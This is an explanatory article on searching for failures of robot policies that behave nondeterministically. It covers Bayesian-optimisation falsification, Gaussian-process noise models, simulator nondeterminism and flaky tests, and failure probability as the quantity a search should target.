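# Searching for failures of robot policies whose outcomes vary from run to run

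## Scenarios, rollouts and failure search

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. Many current policies are neural networks that engineers train on human demonstrations or by trial and error, and nobody can tell from a network's weights where it will fail. Testers therefore run the policy under many different conditions to find those in which it fails. Each run takes simulator time or wears down a real machine, so they use search methods that concentrate most runs on conditions where failure looks likely. Control engineers developed many of these methods for systems that always behave the same way under the same conditions. The methods need rethinking for learned policies, which can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing deliberately changed.

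### A robot arm and a block

Lifting a cube off a table is one of the simplest tests of a robot arm. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated version in which each attempt starts with the cube in a new random place. The policy receives an observation, such as camera images and joint positions, and outputs an action. A controller converts the action into motor torques, a physics engine computes what happens next, and simulated sensors supply the next observation.

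In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) use an arm with seven joints to lift a cube with edges of about 4 cm. The cube starts anywhere within 10 cm of the centre along one axis of the table and within 20 cm along the other. The arm succeeds if the cube's centre rises more than 4 cm above the table.

A *scenario*, written x, is the set of conditions the tester fixes before a run. Here x is just the cube's two starting coordinates, but the pick-and-place scenarios in *ROBOGATE* (2026) have eight settings, including friction, the object's mass and size, and the number of obstacles. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy in one scenario, and it ends in a *verdict* of pass or fail.

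Miyamoto and colleagues ran 100 rollouts for each of five trained copies of a policy and averaged the success rates. That is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it does not show where the policy fails. A policy that lifts the cube 90 times in 100 might fail occasionally wherever the cube is on the table, or nearly always when it is in one corner.

To find the corner, a search needs a *margin* rather than just a pass or fail. A margin is a number for how far a rollout stayed from failing, with values below zero meaning that it failed. For the block, a 4 cm cube, the margin could be the greatest height its centre reaches, minus 4 cm. A lift to 9 cm then scores +5, and a cube that slips at 3.5 cm scores −0.5. A clean miss scores −2 however far from the cube the gripper closed, because the centre of a resting cube is already 2 cm up. This margin therefore can't guide a search among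 the misses. A margin that included the distance between gripper and cube might work better.

Control engineers call the margin *robustness*. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) explain it as how much a trajectory that meets the requirement could be disturbed before violating it. They add that choosing a robustness function takes knowledge of the task and that computing it can be hard.

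### Falsification

This kind of search is usually called *falsification*. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, defines it as showing that the system breaks its specification from at least one initial state. This is much easier than proving that no such state exists, because the search need not be exhaustive. It is also a narrower task than measuring risk. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

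With a margin m(x) in hand, falsification becomes a minimisation problem:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x} \; m(x)$$

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use this setup for several standard control problems. In one, a learned controller must keep a pole on a moving cart within 9 degrees of vertical. The search varies seven quantities, including the pole's mass and length, and any setting with a negative margin is a counterexample.

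One counterexample is enough because the requirement covers every scenario. "The arm lifts the cube from everywhere on the table" is false if the arm fails from a single position. But this assumes that m(x) is a function, with one value for each x. Shahrooei and colleagues write that an instance of the environment determines the trajectory uniquely. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, explicitly make the same working assumption, that the system under test maps each input to one deterministic behaviour. They also want every falsifying point reported, however slight the violation, which is reasonable if the violation recurs every time the scenario is run.

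*ROBOGATE* likewise writes the verdict as a function of only the policy and the scenario x. But one of its eight settings is a noise level for the joint positions, which sets the amount of noise but not the specific errors on each run. Unless the simulator repeats its random draws, the verdict also depends on those draws, which are not part of x.

The field's practices follow from the premise that each input has a single outcome. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between falsification tools, most of them tested on models of engineered systems such as a car's transmission or an aircraft's collision avoidance. The tools typically stop at the first input that breaks the requirement, and an organiser later checks that the submitted inputs do break it. One tool discards any proposed input it has already run, since a second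 run would be wasted. Each tool attempts each requirement ten times, but this is to average over randomness in the search algorithms.

### One turn of the Bayesian optimisation loop

When rollouts are expensive, a common way to do the minimising is *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a cheap statistical model of past results to decide what to run next. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, present it for tuning controllers, where the input is a controller setting and the output a cost. Failure search keeps the loop and swaps in scenarios and margins:

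1. Run a few scenarios to get started. Stenger and colleagues suggest the number of dimensions plus about four, which makes six cube positions.
2. Fit a *surrogate*, the cheap model that predicts the margin in scenarios nobody has run. It is nearly always a *Gaussian process*, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every x.
3. Apply an *acquisition rule*, a formula that scores each candidate scenario from those two numbers, and pick the best.
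4. Run the chosen scenario and record its margin.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and return to the acquisition rule. Stop when the budget runs out or, in falsification, when a margin comes back negative.

The simplest acquisition rule picks the scenario with the lowest plausible margin, which is the predicted margin minus β times the uncertainty. Suppose β is 2. Near the centre of the table, the surrogate predicts +3 cm with an uncertainty of 0.5, for a score of +2. At a spot where the cube barely cleared the threshold, it predicts +0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.4, for a score of −0.6. In an unvisited corner, it predicts +1 with an uncertainty of 2, for a score of −3. The search tries the corner next because its greater uncertainty outweighs its higher predicted margin. With β below 0.5, the search would have returned to the marginal spot instead. Other rules don't use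 β. Shahrooei and colleagues, for example, choose the run they expect to reveal most about where the minimum lies.

The advantage of these methods over picking scenarios at random varies a good deal. On the cart and pole, the lowest margins that Shahrooei and colleagues found averaged −0.0994 with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and −0.0980 with random search, nearly a tie. One of the competition's harder cases requires a simulated car to stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random search failed to break this requirement in all ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations, while a tool that combines tree search with hill-climbing on the margin broke it in eight. The Bayesian optimiser in the same table never broke it, though it had to share one budget among all the requirements for that car.

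### The Gaussian process formulas

The surrogate rests on a simple account of what a rollout measures. The margin recorded on run i is an underlying value plus a random error:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here f(x) is the mean margin in scenario x, and σ² is the variance of the error, which this standard model holds constant across scenarios. The model also uses a *kernel* k(x, x′), a formula for how strongly the mean margins in two scenarios are correlated. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the scenarios and the length-scale ℓ sets how fast the correlation falls with distance. With ℓ at 5 cm, the mean margins for two cube positions 1 cm apart have a correlation of 0.98, and for two positions 15 cm apart the correlation is about 0.01.

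After n rollouts the prediction at any x is a bell curve with mean μₙ(x) and variance sₙ²(x). Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* (2006), derive both, taking the mean margin to be zero before any data arrive:

$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top} (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}$$

$$s_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^{\top} (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_n(x)$$

The vector **k**ₙ(x) holds the kernel values between x and each scenario already run, so nearby runs count for more. **y** is the list of recorded margins. The matrix Kₙ holds the kernel values among the past scenarios. Inverting it prevents double counting, because two runs a millimetre apart carry little more information about the underlying function than one if the noise is small. Adding σ² down the diagonal reduces the weight on any single result. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of past margins. The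 predicted variance is k(x,x), the uncertainty before any data, minus the reduction due to the runs.

If σ² is zero, the predicted curve must pass through every recorded margin, and the uncertainty at those scenarios is zero. Garnett's chapter *Gaussian Processes* illustrates this case beside noisy ones, where the curve may miss the data points and some uncertainty remains even among closely spaced observations. A noise-free model cannot fit two different margins from the same scenario, because a function has only one value at each x. A noisy model can, because each run has its own error even when the scenario is the same, as Rasmussen and Williams point out in a footnote. Each repeat is therefore added as another row of data.

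The variance formula does not include the outcomes **y**, so once the tester has fixed the kernel and σ², the reported uncertainty depends only on where the runs took place. Two rollouts from the same position with margins of +3 and −2 leave the same uncertainty there as two rollouts that both have margins of +0.5. If the noise differs between scenarios, the tester needs a different model.

Testers usually estimate ℓ and σ² from the same data, which can lead them to confuse noise with real variation. Rasmussen and Williams generate points from a known process with a noise level of 0.1, then refit them with the length-scale forced to be too short or too long. When it is too short, the estimated noise drops to 0.00005 and the fitted curve swings sharply between neighbouring points. When it is too long, the estimated noise rises to 0.89 and the curve flattens. In a robot test, a pass and a fail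 from cube positions a few millimetres apart are ambiguous in the same way, because there may be a sharp boundary between them or the policy may be erratic at both positions.

### Outcome noise and model uncertainty

The two variances, σ² and sₙ²(x), measure different things, as an example with coins shows. A coin drawn from a bag of fair coins has a one-half chance of landing heads on its first flip. So does a coin drawn from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. With a coin from the second bag, the first flip reveals the result of every later flip, whereas a fair coin is exactly as unpredictable after a thousand flips as it was before the first.

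The fair coin shows *outcome noise*, variation between repeats under the same conditions. More data helps measure this noise but does not remove it. The trick coin shows *model uncertainty*, ignorance about something fixed, which more data can remove. Most real cases involve both. For example, a bent coin has an unknown bias. After 10 flips with 5 heads, the standard error of the estimated bias is about 0.16. After 10,000 flips with 5,000 heads, it is 0.005, but the next flip is still about equally likely to land heads or tails.

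Classical falsification assumes that each scenario x gives the same outcome on every run. The surrogate's uncertainty about that outcome therefore comes only from not having run x, and a single rollout at x removes it.

The Gaussian process keeps the quantities apart. Stenger and colleagues give the variance of the underlying value as sₙ²(x) and the variance of a fresh noisy run as sₙ²(x) + σ². Suppose the mean margin at one cube position has a standard deviation of 2 cm before any runs, and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. Leaving all other scenarios aside, r repeats there reduce the model variance to 4/(1 + 4r):

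| Rollouts at this position | Uncertainty about the mean margin (cm) | Uncertainty about the next rollout (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The middle column heads for zero. The right-hand column stops at 1 cm, and no budget will push it lower.

### Where the loop breaks

Suppose the acquisition rule selects that cube position for the first time. The cube slips, and the margin is −1 cm. A falsification tool stops here and reports a counterexample. The tester reruns the scenario to see the failure again, and the arm lifts the cube with 2 cm to spare.

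Most of the loop still works in this case. The surrogate has a noise term, so it can account for both results. With the figures above, the first rollout gives an estimated mean margin of −0.8 cm and about an 81 per cent chance that the true mean is below zero. The second moves the estimate to +0.44 cm. The acquisition rule can then work as before.

When outcomes vary from run to run, a single run is no longer enough to characterize a scenario. The stopping test, "margin below zero", made sense when m(x) had one value. Now x has a spread of possible margins, so one negative margin shows that the policy can fail there, but not whether it fails half the time or once in a thousand runs. That rate is the scenario's failure probability. Discarding repeats also becomes a mistake, because a second run of the same x can give a different margin.

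In controller tuning, Stenger and colleagues minimise the expected cost and recommend choosing the final setting by that cost rather than by its luckiest run. A failure search could similarly minimise the mean margin, so one slipped cube would no longer end the search. This is only a partial solution, because a cube position with a comfortably positive mean margin can still occasionally produce a dropped cube, and a search that ranks scenarios by their means may never test that position again.

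## Why the same scenario gives different outcomes

The cube that slipped on one run and rose on the next started at the same two coordinates both times, so the cause of the difference lay outside x. Some of what lies outside x is random by design. A program computes its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting value, and a tester who records the seed can replay the same numbers later. Other differences have no seed, such as those that arise when the parts of a graphics chip finish their sums in a different order. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the first kind intentional nondeterminism and the second unintentional. With s for the seeded draws and u for everything uncontrolled, the margin of a rollout depends on three things:

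$$\text{margin} = m(x, s, u)$$

Classical falsification leaves out s and u. Whether a tester can replay a failure depends on which of the two caused it.

### Action sampling

Many recent policies choose their actions partly at random. People demonstrating how to grasp a cube may approach it from the left or the right, and a policy that learned the average of the two might hit the cube head-on. Diffusion and flow policies avoid this by learning the range of suitable movements and choosing one at random.

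*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes how a flow policy makes the draw. The policy first fills a block A with random numbers from a bell curve, one for each command it is about to issue. A neural network v, which also receives the observation o, then gives the direction in which to shift those numbers, and a few small steps along

$$\frac{dA}{d\tau} = v(A, \tau, o)$$

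turn the noise into a movement. Rounding aside, the same observation and the same starting numbers always give the same movement, so all the randomness is in the starting draw. Diffusion policies follow a stochastic version of this equation, which can add fresh noise at every step. A seed can control the draws in both cases.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran π0.5, a large pretrained flow policy, on a low-cost arm. The policy outputs 50 actions from each random draw, at a target rate of 30 a second, so one draw sets about 1.7 seconds of movement.

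Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the effect of this randomness alone. They tested GR00T-N1.5, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, on a simulated task of moving an object from a cabinet to a counter. They kept the five scenes fixed, let the action noise vary and repeated the experiment ten times. Across the repeats, the success rate of one saved version of the policy ranged from 12 to 28 per cent with 10 trials per scene, and from 19.6 to 22.6 per cent with 100. Yang and colleagues conclude that more trials cannot fully control the randomness. However, the spread shrinks at least as fast as it would for independent coin flips, which seems more reassuring than their conclusion.

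Another version of the policy had an average success rate of about 38 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points when each scene was run 10 times. If every scene had a 38 per cent chance of success, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.9 points. The most likely explanation is that most scenes nearly always passed or nearly always failed. If two scenes always passed and three always failed, the success rate would be 40 per cent, the highest recorded in the experiments with 20 to 50 trials per scene. The effect of action sampling can therefore differ greatly between scenes.

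### Parallel physics and rendering

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same additions in the same order produce the same error every time, so rounding alone does not make a program unpredictable. Results can differ between runs when the order of the additions changes.

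Graphics chips can change the order in which numbers are added, because they split a sum among many threads that run at once. If each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on the chip's scheduler. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds this in some neural-network routines, while in others the software and the shape of the input fix the order completely. The same policy network may therefore be exactly repeatable on one setup but vary slightly between runs on another.

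The same problem arises when physics engines add up contact forces. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators that run on graphics chips. In each one, a steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes with 2 cm edges. They ran 16 identical copies of the scene at once, repeated the batch ten times with all seeds fixed, and measured the average distance between matched cubes after five simulated seconds.

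| Simulator | Between copies in one batch (cm) | Between repeated batches (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 |

Madrona's figures are inflated because its cubes met too little friction and slid far across the table. A tester who repeats a whole batch on Isaac Lab or ManiSkill sees no variation, yet identical scenarios within the batch end up more than 4 cm apart. A scenario's place in the batch therefore affects its outcome, even though x doesn't include it. These results cover one scene on one graphics card, with no policy reacting to what happens.

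Soft objects can diverge much further. In *PhysLDM*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026) ran one scene five times from byte-identical inputs and found matching points on the object up to 442 mm apart at the end. That gap was unusually large. Of 300 other scenes run twice each, 23.7 per cent ended with a difference of more than 1 per cent of the object's size, and 7.7 per cent with more than 5 per cent.

Camera images can vary too. Chance and colleagues list how fast a game engine loads surface textures among the things to control when testing vision. *RoboDojo* (2026), a manipulation benchmark, also acknowledges small differences from rendering and low-level execution, but reports consistent scores for three policies across three graphics cards of the same model. This consistency supports using the scores to rank policies, but it is weaker evidence about individual scenarios, because an average stays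 the same if one scenario changes from pass to fail while another changes from fail to pass.

### Message timing

A driving simulator runs several tasks at once, including physics, sensors, traffic control and the driving system. If the simulation keeps running while the driving system computes, a braking command that takes 60 milliseconds to compute may arrive one frame later than a command that takes 40. The computer's workload then affects how soon the car brakes.

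Game engines often make outcomes depend on the clock in a second way. Chance and colleagues explain that many engines base the length of the next physics step on how long the previous frame took, so a slow frame leads to a longer step and a slightly different trajectory. The usual remedy is a *synchronous mode* with a fixed time step, in which the simulator waits for every message before moving on. Osikowicz and colleagues note that outcomes can still vary in this mode if part of the simulator schedules work by real time instead of simulated time.

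A real robot has no synchronous mode, because the objects around it keep moving while the policy computes. When the policy on Cowling's arm has used up its actions, the control loop waits for it to compute more. The arm pauses for as long as that takes, while a ball that is already rolling keeps rolling.

### Background agents and hand resets

Simulated traffic is often random on purpose. Drivers do not behave identically, so simulators may draw the actions of other cars from a distribution fitted to real behaviour. Virtual sensors may also drop readings at random to imitate real sensors. Reusing a recorded seed should reproduce all of this, but only if the seed is applied to every random generator.

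On hardware, a person or a machine has to reset the scene after each run. Cowling's task was to place a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The operator had 20 seconds between runs to return the balls by hand to one of ten set placements. The written scenario was the same each time, but the balls were probably not in exactly the same places.

Cowling retested some saved policies on the same ten placements, and the totals differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. Results for individual placements changed more than the totals did. Of 56 successes in the first test, 39 succeeded again in the second, and of 44 failures, 23 became successes, so 40 of the 100 results changed. Cowling did not isolate the cause. Possible causes include the placement of the balls, the action noise, the lighting and wear on the balls.

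Some variation comes from scoring errors. Cowling checked the operator's score sheet against the recordings and found that 27 of 1,340 results were wrong. Ten of those were wrong because the operator had swapped neighbouring rows or entered results one row off. Such errors leave the total unchanged but assign a failure to the wrong scenario.

### How a small difference changes the verdict

If two rollouts begin a ten-millionth of a metre apart and the gap doubles every tenth of a second, it will be about 10 cm after two seconds, or 20 doublings. The doubling rate is invented, but contact can produce this kind of growth. A microscopic difference can decide whether a finger touches the cube's edge or misses it, and whether the cube sticks or slides. From then on, the forces in the two rollouts differ. Zhang, Xu and Pan give the example of a soft key dropped on the ground, which fell over in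 different directions on the first and second runs.

Feedback can widen the gap between rollouts further, because a slightly different camera image leads to a slightly different action, which changes the next image. It can also close the gap when a good controller steers back towards the middle of the lane from either side, so two rollouts can differ at every step and still have the same outcome.

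Variation between runs changes the verdict only if the margin is sometimes above zero and sometimes below it. A cube that clears the threshold by 5 cm, give or take 1 mm, passes every time, while one that clears it by half a millimetre on average, with the same spread, sometimes fails. A falsification search ends when it finds a negative margin, which may be only just below zero, where small differences are most likely to change the verdict.

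Chance and colleagues measured how far repeated runs of the same test diverged in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes around a T-junction, with no driving policy involved, and ran six tests 1,000 times each in synchronous mode with a fixed time step. When two cars passed without colliding, a car's position deviated from its average path by at most 3 cm. The maximum was 31 cm when two cars collided and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. In the test where a car hit a pedestrian, a second car not involved in the collision also began to deviate about five seconds later. In tests with only pedestrians, positions varied by less than a billionth of a millimetre.

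The computer's workload also affected how much the runs varied. When Chance and colleagues kept it at or below 75 per cent and discarded everything after a collision, the largest deviation in any test was 0.98 cm. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under heavy load but did not remove it. Large deviations can be rare. In an early trial by the same group, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and the other three were off by more than about 10 cm, so a tester who ran the scenario ten times would probably have called it deterministic.

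### How often driving scenarios are flaky

Chance and colleagues measured variation in positions. Osikowicz and colleagues used two simulators to study how often the variation changes a test result. In CARLA, they tested TransFuser++, a neural network that drives using a camera, a laser scanner and a speedometer, on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, they tested a small three-layer network on randomly generated roads. Because the networks and scenarios also differed, the results do not directly compare the two simulators.

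They first compared the full record of two runs of the same scenario. A record, or *trace*, alternates between what the driving system observed and what it did, with n of each. Each element e is a list of numbers, and *cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Osikowicz and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and multiply over the whole trace:

$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{2n} \frac{\cos(e_k^{1}, e_k^{2}) + 1}{2}$$

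In CARLA, the average score fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4 per cent after 120 seconds. Small differences can produce the low CARLA score because the score is a product. At 20 steps a second, 12 seconds of driving contain 480 elements, and a product of 480 numbers reaches 10 per cent when each is about 99.5 per cent. The measure also uses cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, so light and heavy throttle with no braking or steering count as identical actions.

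Osikowicz and colleagues looked for the first element at which the two traces differed. They attributed the divergence to the simulator if that element was an observation, and to the driving system if it was an action. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them at the first or second observation and only 9 because of the driving system. They conclude that the main cause is how the simulators set up a scenario, and suggest that fixing this could make CARLA much more repeatable. That suggestion is less certain, because an early difference conceals any later ones. Two runs that started identically might still diverge at the first collision.

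They then ran each scenario ten times and counted the violations of each safety requirement. A scenario was flaky if its counts differed between runs. In CARLA, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6 per cent) were flaky, and 46 of those had three or more different sets of counts. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 were flaky. Every CARLA trace had diverged, so in the other 124 CARLA scenarios the driving differed between runs but the violation counts did not.

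The 43.6 per cent includes flaky scenarios that failed every time but in different ways, as when a car hits one vehicle in nine runs and two in the tenth. The share that switched between pass and fail within those ten runs is therefore at most 43.6 per cent, and may be much lower. But ten runs can miss rare outcomes. A scenario that fails one time in 20 passes all ten runs about 60 per cent of the time.

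Violations of two requirements accounted for most of the variation in CARLA. Across the flaky scenarios, the standard deviation of the violation count averaged 0.47 for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic and 0.32 for hitting other vehicles. For every other requirement it averaged 0.06 or less. Osikowicz and colleagues take the low figures to mean that CARLA can test those requirements reliably, but an average over 96 scenarios may be low only because few of them could produce the violation. For collisions with pedestrians, the standard deviation averaged 0.01 but reached 0.63 in one scenario.

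In one of the flakiest scenarios, a car in the next lane cuts in front of the tested car. On one run, the other car accelerates ahead before cutting in, and the crash stops the tested car permanently. On another run, the other car is still behind when it cuts in, and the tested car survives a gentler collision and finishes the route. The policy faces a different hazard on each run, even though the scenario file is the same.

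### Why the figure rose from 31 to 44 per cent

The same researchers had reported a lower figure a year earlier. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found 31.3 per cent of CARLA scenarios flaky, again with ten runs each and the same definition. The gap is more than two standard errors, so it is probably not just chance, but nearly everything else about the test differed between the two studies.

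| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
| Scenarios | 128 segments, about 5 minutes each to run | 220 routes, about 150 m each |
| Maps | 3 | 12 |
| Types of violation counted | 8 | 12 |
| Flaky scenarios | 40 (31.3%) | 96 (43.6%) |

Neither study explains the rise. The longer list of violations probably contributed. The 2025 study did not count driving too slowly, the violation that varied most in 2026, so a scenario that varied only in this respect would have counted as flaky in the second study but not in the first. The newer routes also put a hazard in every scenario, which may bring more of them close to the line between a collision and a near miss. The shorter routes should have reduced flakiness by giving differences less time to grow. Because the studies differ in these ways, the rise is poor evidence that CARLA itself became less repeatable.

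The earlier study also shows that a test's verdict can vary even when the car drives the same way. In its flakiest scenario, the car drove straight through a street barrier on every run because of a software bug, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions.

The 2025 study found no flaky scenarios among 200 in MetaDrive and concluded that the simulator was fully deterministic. But at the 2026 rate of 3 in 1,000, a sample of 200 would contain no flaky scenarios more than half the time.

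Most of this scenario-by-scenario evidence comes from driving. The manipulation and physics-engine results from 2026 are consistent with it, but they cover only a few tasks and mostly do not separate the sources of variation. This evidence does not justify applying the CARLA percentages to robot arms.

### What fixing seeds solves and hides

Fixing the random seed makes intended randomness repeatable. An engineer can replay a run in which the robot dropped a cube, with the same action noise, to look for the cause, or compare two policies in the same traffic. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, assigns a fixed seed to each numbered test run. Its simulator is deterministic once the seed is set, so other groups can reproduce the exact starting states.

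One seed may have to control several random number generators. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a single seed sets the simulator's reset, the order of the tasks and the policy's action noise. Other benchmarks do not control every condition. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports that in RoboTwin, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the same seed can be paired with different written instructions, and the clutter on the table depends on how many runs the program has already completed. It also describes a case in which the robot and objects return to their saved positions, but the program that checks for success still uses target positions from another scene.

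Seeds do not control u. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that Isaac Gym, an older simulator that runs on graphics chips, may not be repeatable even with a fixed seed, because the order of operations can still change. Synchronous mode, a fixed time step and a lightly loaded computer reduce this variation, but measuring what remains requires repeated runs.

Even when a fixed seed makes runs repeat exactly, the result can mislead because it tests a single draw of noise, while the policy in use draws fresh noise each time. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) improves flow and diffusion policies without retraining them by finding one noise vector that works well and reusing it. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes a related method that trains a second policy to choose the starting noise. If choosing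 the noise can improve a policy, a score from one fixed draw may overstate or understate how well the policy performs in use.

The greater danger for failure search is that fixed seeds can make random failures look like weak spots. Suppose an arm drops the cube in one rollout out of five, wherever the cube starts. A tester tries 100 starting positions on a perfectly repeatable simulator, each with its own fixed seed. About 20 positions fail, and each fails every time when the tester reruns it ten times with the same seed. The policy is no more likely to fail at these positions than anywhere else on the table, and the reruns add no information about how often it fails.

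## Failure probability as the target of the search

A fixed seed tests one draw of noise, but a tester usually wants to know how often the arm would drop the cube under fresh draws. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the verdict of a rollout as c(x, Z), which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester sets x. Z is everything else that affects the outcome, in the policy or its surroundings, and the tester can neither set it nor see it. It includes both the seeded draws s and the uncontrolled differences u. The *failure probability* of a scenario is the chance that a fresh rollout of it fails:

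$$p(x) = \Pr\big(c(x, Z) = 1\big)$$

The *overall risk* is the average of p(x) over the scenarios expected in use. If w(x) describes how often each scenario comes up, then

$$R = \int p(x)\, w(x)\, dx$$

Suppose the arm drops the cube half the time when the cube starts in one corner of the table, and 2 per cent of the time when it starts anywhere else. If 1 per cent of cubes start in the corner, the overall risk of a drop is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.5 per cent.

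Structural engineers use the same two quantities. *Reliability analysis of non-deterministic models using stochastic emulators* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024) defines them for simulators that give different outputs for the same inputs. For a wind turbine, x is the design and Z is the wind that happens to blow. Research on vehicle testing does not always make the distinction. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) also averages over the scenarios expected in use, but it averages an indicator that is 1 if the scenario causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Neither value describes a flaky scenario, which fails on only some runs, so the definition needs p(x) in place of the indicator.

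### Why the mean margin misleads

Minimising the mean margin can lead a search to the wrong scenario. Suppose the margins in scenario A have a mean of 0.5 cm and a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, while those in scenario B have a mean of 1.0 cm and a standard deviation of 1.0 cm. If the margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the failure probability is the area of the curve below zero:

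$$p = \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Zero is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean in A and one below it in B, so A fails 0.6 per cent of the time and B fails 15.9 per cent of the time. A search for the lowest mean picks A, where the first failure would take about 160 rollouts on average, compared with about six in B.

Subtracting β times the surrogate's uncertainty does not solve this, because that uncertainty is about the mean. After 100 rollouts of each scenario, it would be about 0.02 cm for A and 0.1 cm for B. With β = 2, the scores are 0.46 and 0.80, so the rule still selects A, and more data would widen the gap between the scores.

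The formula also implies that if σ is the same in every scenario, the scenario with the lowest mean has the highest failure probability, so a tester can safely search for the lowest mean. The standard Gaussian process assumes a constant σ, so a tester who uses one cannot tell from the model that the two targets may differ.

Margins need not follow a bell curve at all. An arm that lifts the cube with 5 cm to spare on 80 per cent of runs and misses it completely on the rest, for a margin of −2 cm, has a mean margin of +3.6 cm. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, split the mean into its parts:

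$$\text{mean margin} = (1-p)\, m_{\text{pass}} + p\, m_{\text{fail}}$$

The two m terms are the average margins of the passing and failing runs. Bartocci and colleagues study biochemical systems, including one that settles at either a high or a low number of molecules. In their simulations, about 46 per cent of runs met a requirement to settle above 300 molecules. The mean margin was −53, but passing runs averaged +170 and failing runs −240, so the mean was not typical of either group. They expect the mean margin to increase with the probability of success in most cases, but warn that it can be large even when success is unlikely.

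### Four goals for a search

"Find the failures" can mean at least four things once outcomes vary. The table applies each to the arm with the bad corner.

| Goal | What counts as success | Result for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure, quickly | One failed rollout, after as few rollouts as possible | A dropped cube, from anywhere |
| The worst scenario | A scenario whose p(x) is at or near the highest | A position in the corner |
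| Every scenario above a threshold | The set of scenarios with p(x) above, say, 10 per cent | The whole corner and nothing else |
| Overall risk | An estimate close to R | About 2.5 per cent |

Uesato and colleagues score a search for any failure by the expected number of rollouts it needs to find one. If the tester knew p(x), the best strategy would be to run the scenario with the highest p(x) repeatedly, because no other scenario is more likely to produce a failure. In the corner, this would take two rollouts on average. But the tester has to learn p(x) from verdicts. Testing positions drawn at random from their distribution in use would take about 40 rollouts, and the first dropped cube would come from outside the corner four times out of five, so the search would usually succeed without finding the weak spot.

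Finding the worst scenario is harder to score, because nobody observes p(x) directly. One dropped cube is weak evidence that a position is the worst on the table, and even ten drops in ten rollouts do not rule out a worse position elsewhere. The worst scenario may also matter little in practice. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each expected to cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may improve safety less than fixing a few common faults. Reducing the corner's failure probability to 2 per cent would lower the arm's overall risk only from 2.5 to 2 per cent, even though the corner is 25 times as dangerous as the rest of the table.

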